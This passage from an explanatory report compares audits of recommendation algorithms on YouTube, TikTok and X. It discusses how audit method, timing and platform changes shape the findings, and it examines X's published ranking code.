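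Neither team gave YouTube a viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought this mattered little, because it would be odd for YouTube to apply "vastly different criteria" to people who were logged in. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, replied that recommenders exist to tailor their suggestions, and that papers by YouTube's own engineers describe watch history as an input. On this view, the study describes what happens to a new visitor but is little evidence about anyone else. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* acknowledges the same gap. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* added personalization and found that YouTube did promote extreme content.

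### What YouTube changed in 2019

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin to recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos would stay on the site, and a channel's subscribers might still see them among their recommendations. The change would be gradual and at first would affect only a very small set of videos in the United States. YouTube also said it had made hundreds of other changes to recommendations in the previous year.

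Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported in June that views of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. The company hoped to extend the system to more countries by the end of the year, and it reached the United Kingdom in August, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands New “Borderline Content”-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K* (2019). In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes since January and an average fall of 70%. This second figure compares four weeks in September and October with January. It isn't directly comparable with the June figure because it measures watch time instead of views and leaves out recommendations from channels the viewer subscribes to.

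Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected their recommendations after the announcement, while the rollout was still under way. Only three of the seven locations they connected through were in the United States. The other four were in Canada, Switzerland and Brazil, where YouTube had probably not yet introduced the change, so their data may mix recommendations from the old and new systems. Ledwich and Zaitsev's results also describe 2019, but as overall totals that do not separate the months before a given change from those after it.

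### Audits that repeated a measurement

The best evidence that the system changed comes from *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), which used a constant method to collect recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. The team took the first 20 "watch next" suggestions from the latest video on each of more than a thousand news and information channels, using US connections and no viewing history. Software then estimated from each suggested video's text and comments whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. At the threshold the team chose, 78% of the videos the software flagged did promote one, and it flagged 86% of all the videos that did.

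Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018, fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% at the start of June. That fall is close to the 70% drop YouTube later announced. But Faddoul and colleagues also calculated the share with more weight given to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see. On that measure the share rebounded after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of YouTube's January 2019 announcement. Measuring from that January also makes the fall look larger, because it came soon after what the team calls a "conspiracy boom".

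This change does not explain why the two 2019 studies disagree. Horta Ribeiro's team collected its data around the low point in conspiracy recommendations, so if timing were the cause, their study should have been the more reassuring one. However, conspiracy videos differ from alt-right videos, and the channels available on YouTube were also changing. Ledwich and Zaitsev note that a few channels on the earlier study's alt-right list were no longer on YouTube by the time they wrote.

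A second repeat had a more complicated result. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues re-ran part of a mid-2019 sock-puppet audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). In March 2021, their automated accounts watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and recorded what YouTube offered next. The researchers rated each result 1 if it promoted the theory, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked it. Search scores gave more weight to results near the top of the page. Because of YouTube's promises, the researchers expected lower scores than in 2019.

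| Topic | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.20 | −0.47 |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32* | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00* | −0.80 | −0.63* |

Only three of the ten comparisons show a statistically significant change (marked with an asterisk), and two of those are for the worse. The average across all topics hardly changed. On vaccines, however, the top recommendation was a debunking video 19% of the time, down from 77%, mostly because neutral videos replaced them.

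Tomlein and colleagues do not attribute all of this to YouTube's ranking. The pandemic had brought many new vaccine videos, one flat-earth channel had become much more active, and some "chemtrails" results were about a new Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. Their method also differed from the original study's. They ran ten accounts per topic instead of one, showed each account twice as many conspiracy videos, and reused accounts after clearing their history, whereas the earlier team had created 150 new ones. In a trial run, even identical accounts shared only about 70% of their recommended videos.

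This audit compares its results with measurements from the middle of 2019, close to the low point that Faddoul and colleagues recorded, when YouTube had already made some of its changes that year. The audit therefore doesn't prove that the changes failed. It shows that recommendations on these five topics did not improve much further by March 2021, but it can't show whether they had improved since 2018.

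### Testing the methods themselves

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, held the date constant instead and varied the method. They probably ran their tests in 2022, judging by recommended videos about Will Smith, Johnny Depp and Amber Heard. Each automated viewer first watched 32 training videos, either obscure conspiracy material or popular videos on the same topics. It then opened a seed video and followed recommendations for ten steps from there. The researchers ran viewers with different settings side by side, seconds apart, so that a change at YouTube would affect them all.

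They also ran viewers with identical settings to see how much results vary by chance. The "effect" in the table below is the difference between viewers with different settings minus the difference between viewers with identical settings. An effect near zero means changing the setting made no more difference than running the same audit twice.

| Choice | Average views of recommended videos (millions) | Effect (millions) |
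|---|---|---|
| First step or tenth step | 13.73 or 5.97 | 5.86* |
| Popular or obscure seed, after obscure training | 4.93 or 1.72 | 2.87* |
| History cleared or kept | 12.34 or 8.47 | 2.65* |
| Popular or obscure training, with obscure seed | 4.32 or 1.80 | 1.82* |
| Popular or obscure seed, after popular training | 10.71 or 7.78 | 1.51* |
| Popular or obscure training, with popular seed | 7.15 or 4.94 | 0.84* |
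| Logged in or cookies only | 9.20 or 7.72 | 0.05 |
| Real click or direct link | 7.62 or 6.93 | 0.02 |
| Watched 100% or 50% of each training video | 7.69 or 7.84 | −0.29 |
| Watched 50% or 25% | 12.13 or 9.55 | −1.03 |
| Watched 25% or 10% | 14.11 or 13.59 | −0.85 |

The single seed video had more influence than the 32 videos before it, which Chandio and colleagues call a recency bias. Depth had the most influence, and ten steps in, the recommendations also came from a narrower range of channels. Logging in made no detectable difference compared with keeping YouTube's cookies in the browser. Watch time and the way the viewer opened a video also had no detectable effect. These null results are tentative because each rests on only eight runs. Watching 50% of a video rather than 25%, for example, could plausibly change the result by anywhere from −3.5 million to 1.5 million views.

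In the table, viewers who watched half of each training video appear in two comparisons with the same settings, but their recommended videos averaged 7.84 million views in one and 12.13 million in the other. The gap may be due to chance, since each group had four runs, or YouTube's inventory may have shifted between the two batches of runs. Anyone comparing runs across the batches could have mistaken this gap for an effect of the method.

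These results help resolve McCann's dispute with Ledwich and Zaitsev, who were apparently right that being logged in matters little in itself. But YouTube had a history of 32 watched videos for the cookie-only viewers in this test and none for the anonymous visitor of 2019, and clearing the history changed the recommendations substantially. Tomlein's team also found that watch history affected recommendations for some topics. After 40 videos promoting 9/11 conspiracy theories, the share of recommendations that promoted them rose from 14% to 43%, but no such bubble appeared for the moon landing.

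Chandio and colleagues measured popularity, channel diversity and topic, but not how extreme a video was. So they showed that methods can produce conflicting results, but not that methods caused any particular conflict. They suspect that methods explain why one later audit found that YouTube's recommendations lean left in the United States and another found that they lean right. Those audits differed in seed videos, account handling and watch time, though watch time is an unlikely cause, given Chandio and colleagues' own results.

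### Separating what users choose from what YouTube recommends

The later studies also conflict because they compare different things. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained sock puppets on political videos, then recorded the homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions. Their results, as Chandio and colleagues summarize them, indicate that YouTube pushes users towards increasingly biased and radical political content. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, observed real American users in 2020 and applied a strict definition of a "rabbit hole". They concluded that people with high racial or gender resentment sought out extremist channels and were not driven there by recommendations.

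In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue that neither studies of what people watched nor audits that follow recommendations isolate the recommender's effect, because neither shows what people would have watched without recommendations. As an invented example, suppose a viewer who follows YouTube's suggestions sees videos with an average partisanship of 0.10. An auditor would rightly report biased recommendations. But if the same viewer would have chosen videos averaging 0.15 without recommendations, the recommender made that person's viewing more moderate.

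Hosseinmardi's team built the missing comparison from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 real viewing histories, each 120 videos long. Ninety-three came from the group that watched mostly far-right news, which made up only 1.12% of all the histories, because a random sample would have contained too few of them. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, and the remaining two picked at random, one from the sidebar and one from the homepage. The researchers defined

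preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. In the team's statistical model, the baseline was 0.047 for the homepage rule, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for a random sidebar suggestion. Every ten extra far-right videos in the first 60 added another 0.02 to 0.03. For centrist users the gap was small. The model explains under 7% of the variation between videos, so individual values vary widely around these averages.

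In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage took longer to adjust, especially for bots with the longer history. This fits the recency bias that Chandio's team found. An auditor who records the homepage may therefore report a more persistent bubble than one who records the sidebar on the same day.

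The design treats what real users watched in 2021 and 2022 as their preference, but those choices were already partly a result of YouTube's recommendations, and recommendations from earlier years may have changed users' tastes. If the recommender had slowly drawn someone towards the far right, it would look moderate in this experiment, because by then the person would be choosing far-right videos unprompted. The experiment is convincing about what the system did over the next 60 videos, but it can't rule out that YouTube had shaped the preferences viewers brought with them.

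### What each explanation can account for

Faddoul and colleagues used the same method throughout, so the fall in conspiracy recommendations during 2019 came from a change in YouTube's system. Such changes may also explain why later findings were less alarming than the warnings of 2018. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period since the 2019 changes, but they have no earlier measurement to show that those changes made the difference.

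Differences in method better explain the conflict between the two 2019 studies, and probably the one between Haroon's audit and the counterfactual bots. The latter two studies both came well after the 2019 changes, and the invented example shows how both results can be true. Neither explanation fits the vaccine results in the Tomlein audit well. Such a large jump probably had more to do with how the pandemic changed the videos available than with ranking or how the team ran its accounts.

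Chen and colleagues found that the users they studied reached extremist videos largely through subscriptions and links from other sites. YouTube's 2019 changes may explain the role of subscriptions, since they reduced recommendations of borderline videos but left subscribers' recommendations largely alone. Subscriptions may also have been the main route all along. Nobody can now settle which explanation is right without comparable records of real users from 2018.

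Although an auditor can repeat an old method on today's YouTube, no one can test the 2018 system with a new one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that researchers cannot obtain the full history of YouTube's recommendations, and each surviving dataset contains only what one team chose to record. Researchers cannot use either of the 2019 datasets to learn what that year's system would have recommended to someone who had just watched 60 far-right videos, because neither team tested this. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found a similar problem with old audits of that platform.

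More recent work has partly shifted its focus away from the recommender. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism as a product of both what creators make and what viewers want, with the platform's incentives influencing both. If that is right, an audit of recommendations misses part of YouTube's effect even when no one disputes the audit's date or method.

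## TikTok in 2025: an earlier audit repeated

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, published in 2025, a team led by Matej Mosnar at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia tried to repeat two earlier audits as faithfully as possible. Two team members had helped re-run a YouTube audit in 2021. The TikTok results differed from the originals in several ways, but it is much less clear how far TikTok's recommender caused the differences.

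### The original audits

TikTok's main feed, For You, shows short videos that the recommender picks from across the platform. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, tested what influences this feed. They ran pairs of automated accounts on TikTok's website between late June and mid-August 2021. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through the same number of videos, but one also took an extra action, such as liking some of them. If their feeds diverged more than those of two accounts that only scrolled, the extra action had probably influenced the recommendations.

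Following a creator had the strongest effect. Liking a video and watching it for longer had weaker effects of similar size. Boeker and Urman ranked liking second in their abstract but watching second in their results.

In the other audit, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou (2024) combined automated accounts with data from real users. They labelled each recommended video as "exploitation" of interests the user had already shown or "exploration" of new ones. According to the later team, the 2024 audit found that 30–50% of videos reflected the user's known interests.

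Boeker and Urman warned that their findings might be accurate only for a short time, because TikTok changes its algorithm periodically. They may have recorded some of those changes. The difference between paired feeds dropped regularly around weekends, which they attributed to software releases. They smoothed out the drops by averaging the values on either side. If their explanation was right, this removed evidence of the changes they had warned about.

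### The tests of early 2025

Mosnar and colleagues collected their data in January and February 2025. Each test used a control account and a "personalised" account, both new, running at the same time. They logged in for four sessions about a day apart and scrolled through 250 videos each time, or 1,000 in all. By default, both accounts used the English-language website through a US connection and watched each video to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. The personalised account differed in one respect:

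| Factor | What the personalised account did differently |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, to measure how much feeds differ by chance |
| Location | Connected from Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine |
| Watching | Spent longer on 25 random videos per session, or on videos with chosen hashtags |
| Liking | Liked 10 random videos per session, all videos with chosen hashtags, or all videos by 30 popular creators |
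| Following | Followed 5 or 10 random creators per session |

In some of the watching tests, the accounts played ordinary videos for only a quarter of their length, so playing half of a video counted as a longer view. The hashtags covered broad interests such as food, pets and gaming. The team had to update the 2021 list, which included "euro2020", a hashtag for that summer's football championship.

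### The fall from 35% to 10%

When both accounts in a pair behaved identically, their feeds were on average about 10% similar, compared with 35% in 2021. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse.

But the two percentages measure different things. Both use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets together:

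J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

In 2021, A and B were the posts in two feeds, so 35% means that both accounts saw about a third of all the posts that either saw. In 2025, A and B were the hashtags on two videos. The team calculated J for every pair of videos, one from each feed, and averaged the results.

Suppose two accounts see the same four videos, about cooking, football, chess and cats, and no two of the videos share a hashtag. The 2021 method gives 100%, because the feeds are identical. The 2025 method gives 25%, because only 4 of the 16 pairings match. If the accounts saw the same 250 videos, again with no shared hashtags, the 2025 method would give 0.4%.

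Real videos share hashtags, and in 2025 the videos within a single account's feed were about 20% similar to one another. Two accounts with identical feeds would therefore have scored about 20%. A score of 10% is half of that, and readers cannot tell from it how many posts the accounts had in common. The fall from 35% to 10% is not evidence that TikTok shows people more varied videos than it did in 2021, though it may well do so. The team released its data, so someone could probably count the shared posts and make the comparison properly.

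The 10% also seems inconsistent with the team's location tests, in which the US control accounts were 25–38% similar to one another on the Jaccard index. The researchers don't explain why these figures are so much higher.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Mosnar and colleagues also used a more lenient measure called "basic match". It counts two videos as 100% similar if they share even one hashtag, or if a hashtag on one contains a hashtag on the other. If one video has the hashtags "cat" and "funny" and another has "cutecat" and "kitten", the Jaccard index is 0%, but basic match gives 100%.

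In the location tests, the Jaccard similarity between most non-US accounts and the US accounts was only about a tenth of the similarity among the US accounts. On basic match, those non-US accounts were about 65% similar to the US accounts, which were 80–90% similar to one another. Location clearly matters on both measures, as it did in 2021, but the size of its effect depends heavily on which measure is used.

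Which user action seems to matter most depends on the measure. The team compared an account's first 125 videos with its last 125 on two measures. The first was popularity, on the theory that a more personal feed contains more niche videos with fewer plays. The second was the basic-match similarity between the personalised account's feed and its control's, which should fall as the feed becomes more personal. For accounts with set interests, the team also tracked the share of videos that matched those interests.

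| Measure | Watching | Liking and following |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in popularity when the account chose videos or creators at random | 2% (control accounts: 38%) | 67% (control accounts: 18%) |
| Change in similarity to the control's feed | Down 1–2% | Roughly unchanged or up, by as much as 9% for random likes |
| Share of videos matching set interests | Rose steadily | For likes, fell at first, then overtook watching after about 1,000 videos |

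Random likes and follows had a large effect on popularity, and random watching seemed to have the opposite effect. When the accounts had set interests, popularity fell by about two-thirds for all of them, including controls. Watching had the largest effect on similarity, which is the basis for the study's main finding that watching had replaced following as the strongest signal. Liking eventually overtook watching on the share of matching videos, at 1,000 videos. The four planned sessions ended at about the same point, so there can't be much data beyond it.

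The finding about watching therefore depends on changes of 1% or 2% on one measure, and the team does not report testing whether these are larger than chance would produce. The team repeated four of the tests with new accounts and saw no significant differences, but these did not include random watching, random liking or following. The result for random liking comes from a single pair of accounts.

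The evidence on viewing time is somewhat clearer. Playing a matching video twice had little more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times noticeably increased the share of similar videos. The earlier audits had found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that the recommender may have changed, but they also point out a flaw in the older work: accounts sometimes watched less of the videos they were supposed to like than of the others. Correcting that flaw could have changed the result even if TikTok had stayed the same.

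One older result seems to have held up. About 36% of videos in the 2025 tests had at least one of the account's chosen hashtags, within the 30–50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues found. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the chosen hashtags included "love" and "fun", which many videos would have matched without any personalisation.

### The missing likes and follows

After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The team saw the same gap for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following did not seem to work on the website even for human users.

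This is a serious problem for the claim that the recommender now gives more weight to watching than to following. If TikTok discarded follows from the website, the recommender had no record of the difference between the two accounts in a following test. Watching would then have appeared to have more effect no matter how much weight the recommender gave to follows. Boeker and Urman had also used the website, and following clearly affected their feeds in 2021, so something probably did change. But the change may have been in how the website passes on a follow, while the recommender treated follows from the app as before. In that case, most people's feeds might not have changed in this respect, because most people use the app.

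It is also possible that the recommender used these actions but TikTok left them out of the records. Nobody seems to have checked the records in 2021, so there is no earlier check to compare with. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may have biased their comparison.

If TikTok ignored likes, the account that liked random videos was effectively identical to its control, and the 9% rise in similarity between their feeds happened by chance. That rise is more than four times the largest change credited to watching. So either TikTok did count the likes, or chance can produce bigger changes than the one behind the main finding.

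Auditing the app would avoid this problem, though it is technically harder. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a new method for doing so and notes that earlier studies mainly used the web version. However, results from the app will not be directly comparable with those from 2021, because the method will have changed as well as the date.

### Why the repeat was so expensive

The replication took about nine person-months over five months. (KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary for general readers, describes the whole project as seven months long.) Some obstacles came from the earlier researchers and others from TikTok.

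The code from the 2021 audit lacked essential parts, such as a description of its database, which the team had to work out for itself. The link to the other audit's code no longer worked. The published papers left out details such as how long accounts should watch a video, and in places their descriptions contradicted the code. The earlier researchers also had not released the videos shown to their accounts. This matters most for judging change, because without those videos nobody can tell how much of a difference comes from new content and how much from ranking.

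Even with complete code, the team could not have run the old audit without changes, because TikTok had altered the structure of its web pages. It did so several more times during the study, and the pages also differed between countries. KInIT gives the example of a bot that looks for a button marked "Allow All" and gets stuck when TikTok renames it "Accept". Such a change stops an audit from running but is not evidence that the recommender has changed.

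Changes in what fills the feed can affect an audit's results. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, both far more than in the earlier audits. TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States on 18 January 2025, just before a legal deadline for selling its American business, may also have affected the results. It happened during the two months when the team collected its data, mostly with US accounts, but the paper does not mention it.

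TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. The design called for 42 accounts, two for each test and repeat, so the bans removed nearly half. TikTok banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team gave up on testing there. The researchers suspect that the bans were caused by their proxy servers, which made accounts appear to be in a given country, because some of the servers were not in the country advertised. Bans can distort findings as well as delay them. The German account's feed looked unusually similar to the American ones, perhaps because TikTok flagged the account before it had completed its four sessions.

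### The American version after January 2026

A year after the audit, on 22 January 2026, a new company called the TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over TikTok's US business. A 2024 law had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the business or see it banned. ByteDance kept 19.9%, while Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%.

ByteDance also kept the recommendation algorithm. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance would let the new company adapt the algorithm for American users, which avoided the need for Beijing to approve a sale. Retraining alone can reorder a feed, and according to an announcement on Silver Lake's website, the joint venture would "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud.

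It is harder to establish what the company has done. In early February, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the takeover, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). On 6 March, the joint venture's top lawyer wrote to the White House that the venture was retraining the algorithm on US user data. The letter became public through the Justice Department's legal opinion of 16 July, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026).

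Markey (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter of 29 May that the company had published neither a timetable nor a progress report. He asked which models it would retrain, whether the data would include users' behaviour or only their profiles, and when the new models would go into service. On this evidence, retraining had probably begun by March 2026, using data from American users. The company had not said by the end of May whether a retrained model was choosing anyone's videos, and the July opinion relies on the March letter.

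Two legal documents differ on whether the US app is still the same TikTok. The Justice Department concluded that a ban on TikTok on government devices doesn't cover the American version, even though it looks identical to the old one, partly because the joint venture is revising the algorithm. It based this on a letter from the company, not on a test of the feed. In a court filing, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), two investors in rival companies and a former ByteDance employee allege that the American and global businesses still share machine-learning models and staff, and that the app has the same identification number in Apple's US store as in Serbia and Pakistan. The identification number is weak evidence about ranking, since one app can use different recommenders in different countries.

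The best outside evidence comes from eight academics who investigated claims that the new owners were suppressing political videos. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026) reports that new posts on every topic they tracked fell almost to zero on 25 January and then recovered. The topics included recipes and the Oscars, so a data-centre outage explains the drop better than censorship does. But the academics could not examine people's For You feeds directly or rule out a change to the recommender. One of them, Benjamin Guinaudeau, told NPR that TikTok can say almost anything about changes to its algorithm "and we can't verify it".

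That study compared TikTok before and after the takeover, but nobody appears to have published a comparison between the American recommender and the one ByteDance runs elsewhere. Researchers would have to show that the gap between, say, German and American feeds had widened or narrowed since the takeover, because feeds already differed between countries when ByteDance ran them all. The data that Mosnar and colleagues released could provide a rough starting point for France, Romania and Ukraine, though only from one account in each.

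A finding about TikTok therefore needs to include the country, the date and whether the researchers used the website or the app. The 2025 audit was partly a response to EU rules that require audits of large platforms, but its tests of watching, liking and following all used American connections. The results apply to the website that ByteDance served to US visitors a year before the sale. If the joint venture has since started using a retrained model, they may now be a better guide to Europe, where ByteDance still runs the recommender, than to the United States.

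Publication delays add to the confusion. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 sock-puppet experiments. It was published in *Nature* the same year that TikTok's new American owners took control, so a reader could easily blame them for the partisan skew, even though they took over more than a year after the elections.

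## X from 2023 to 2026: what published ranking code shows

Outsiders cannot check what TikTok says about its algorithm, but they can read much of the code behind X's For You feed, the app's default. X publishes the code on GitHub, a software-sharing site that dates every saved change. Researchers can use this record to work out only roughly which system was running when, because X has released code at long intervals and withheld the ranking weights for much of the time.

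### Six releases in three and a half years

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. He wrote that any interested person could determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Social Media Today reported at the time that the company withheld code it thought would endanger users' safety and privacy or help bad actors. X has since made two substantial updates to that repository (a collection of code and its history). In January 2026 it published a second repository with rewritten code.

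| Date | What X published | Ranking weights |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | First version of the old repository | Listed in a companion file |
| July 2023 | Update to the old repository | 17, with default values |
| September 2025 | Second update, adding labels from Grok, X's language model | 30, all zero by default |
| 20 January 2026 | New repository with a Grok-based ranking model | Withheld |
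| 15 May 2026 | Small trained model that anyone can run, content classifiers, code for placing advertisements | Withheld |
| 13 August 2026 | Filters, spam scoring and much fuller code for the ranking model | Published |

Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, wrote that X never updated the 2023 code, and Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) repeated this a month later. The repository's history contradicts both articles, but the writers' frustration is understandable, because Musk said on the day of the first release that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Even at one round of changes every 48 hours, almost 400 rounds would separate the July 2023 code from the September 2025 code.

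On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to release an update every four weeks, with notes for developers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The code came out on 20 January. A four-week schedule would have brought seven more releases by 13 August, but only two are on record, on 15 May and 13 August. The May notes, included in *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) from Musk's AI company xAI, list seven changes but give no dates for when they reached users. A copy of the repository from after the May release has only three saved changes in its history, so there could have been at most one other release between January and May.

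In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase, "with no exceptions", after a security review. He said outside reviewers would confirm that the published code was the code in use. The August release did not include the entire codebase, but Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report at length, puts it at 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some unnamed academics saw the code in advance. But reading the code does not show whether X's servers run it, which is what Musk had said reviewers would confirm. The company's GitHub page, now headed SpaceXAI, lists the repository as updated on 10 September 2026 but does not show what changed.

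### From hand-built features to a Grok-based model

According to the newsletter helloai, the 2023 system was a patchwork that different teams had built over a decade, with hundreds of hand-engineered features. A feature is a piece of information about a post, its author or the viewer that engineers choose to compute for the ranking model. One feature, TweepCred, rated an account's reputation from 0 to 100 based on who followed it. A system called SimClusters sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, which helped X find posts likely to interest each viewer.

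The new repository replaces most of this with a model called Phoenix, and xAI writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix finds posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by turning the viewer's history and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. To rank posts, it uses the viewer's past likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of each of 15 reactions to each candidate post. X still combines these estimates into a score using ranking weights. The model cannot compare candidates with one another, so a post's score does not depend on the rest of the batch.

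"Grok" refers to two different things in this section. In the September 2025 code, Grok is a language model that labels posts, for example as spam. Phoenix uses only Grok's design. xAI adapted the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, from its earlier Grok-1 release to learn from records of user behaviour. So a "Grok-based" ranking does not mean that a chatbot reads each post and decides whether to show it.

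The change is also hard to date. Musk announced in May 2025 that a lightweight version of Grok would replace the algorithm. The September 2025 code includes Phoenix, but it is off by default and an older model, Navi, does the scoring. In January 2026, X published a repository in which Phoenix ranks everything. Neither repository gives the date when X moved users from Navi to Phoenix, so a researcher with feed data from November 2025 cannot tell from the code which model ranked those feeds.

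X also seems to have removed less of the old system than the May description suggests. The copy of the repository from after the May release contains only Rust and Python. By August, according to Pensler, about 24% of the code was in Scala and nearly 8% in Java, the main languages of the old repository. The code also included SimClusters again, as a source of posts from accounts users don't follow. X had probably been running these components all along and left them out of the earlier releases, though it may have reintroduced them over the summer.

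Researchers who looked at the January code told Engadget that X had become more opaque, because more decisions now happen inside neural networks (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*). Narayanan, analysing the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that it was already a standard system for predicting engagement, whose models Twitter could not publish. But the old system surrounded its models with explicit rules that anyone could read in the code, such as one that doubled the scores of paying accounts. A trained model might favour the same accounts without any line of code that shows it.

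### Tracing the feed backwards

In November, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, published a code-level audit of the old repository. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one was about news apps.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer used X's public statements to choose which components to inspect, such as Grok and paid verification. They then worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished timeline, following each decision to the components and data behind it. At every component they checked whether the code is reachable, meaning that some part of the published For You system calls it. They traced each reachable component until they found its source or the trace led outside the repository, and sorted the components into four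 classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula for putting reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The reduction for posts from unfollowed accounts |
| III, interface only | A request to an outside service and the type of answer | The component that attaches Grok's labels |
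| IV, opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" content |

The reputation formula shows how much Class I code can reveal. If r is an account's raw score from the network of followers, then

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r)

rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and 100. A raw score of 0.0001 gives 82, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. But the release omits the data needed to calculate r for a real account. It also leaves out the ranking model that receives the result, so nobody outside X can say how much difference a reputation of 82 makes.

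### One reply, reduced to 0.5625 of its score

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer trace a paying user's reply that X might show to someone who does not follow that user. X finds the reply through one of about 35 sources, which it switches on or off outside the published code (Class II). Fixed rules remove the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it (Class I). X then adds information from external services, including whether the author has a paid checkmark (Class III).

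Next, Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 reactions, and X combines them using weights that the repository does not disclose. Call the result S. The code reduces it once because the viewer does not follow the author and again because the post is a reply:

final score = S × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 × S

With these factors, the reply needs a base score about 78% higher than an original post from a followed account to rank equally with it. Four filters, if X has turned them on, then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, X mixes the remaining posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and other modules. One module, a video carousel, relies on a product whose code is missing altogether (Class IV).

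The figure of 0.5625 is precise, but it is weak evidence of what any viewer saw, because each 0.75 is a default that X can override, with different values for different groups of users. X must have overridden at least some of the defaults in the code, because all 30 ranking weights are zero by default. With those weights, S would be zero for every post, and the code would have no basis for ranking one post above another. The repository does not show which defaults X changed. It allows most of the weights to be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so the permitted ranges do not help identify the values X used.

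### The 13 missing components

Working backwards in this way, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that runs in the published system depends on something X did not publish.

| Part of the system | What is missing | What it would tell an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Navi; Phoenix | How X scores posts, and how much paid verification counts |
| Measures of interest and reputation | The services behind SimClusters scores; the data and settings for TweepCred | How much these measures affect ranking |
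| Grok's labels | The prompts and model; the label definitions; the codes for topic categories | How a post comes to count as spam or "low quality" |
| Lists of content and accounts | The source of the "evergreen" table; the contents of the evergreen video index; the source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | Who or what gets special treatment, and why |
| Video carousel | The whole product | How X chooses and ranks these videos |
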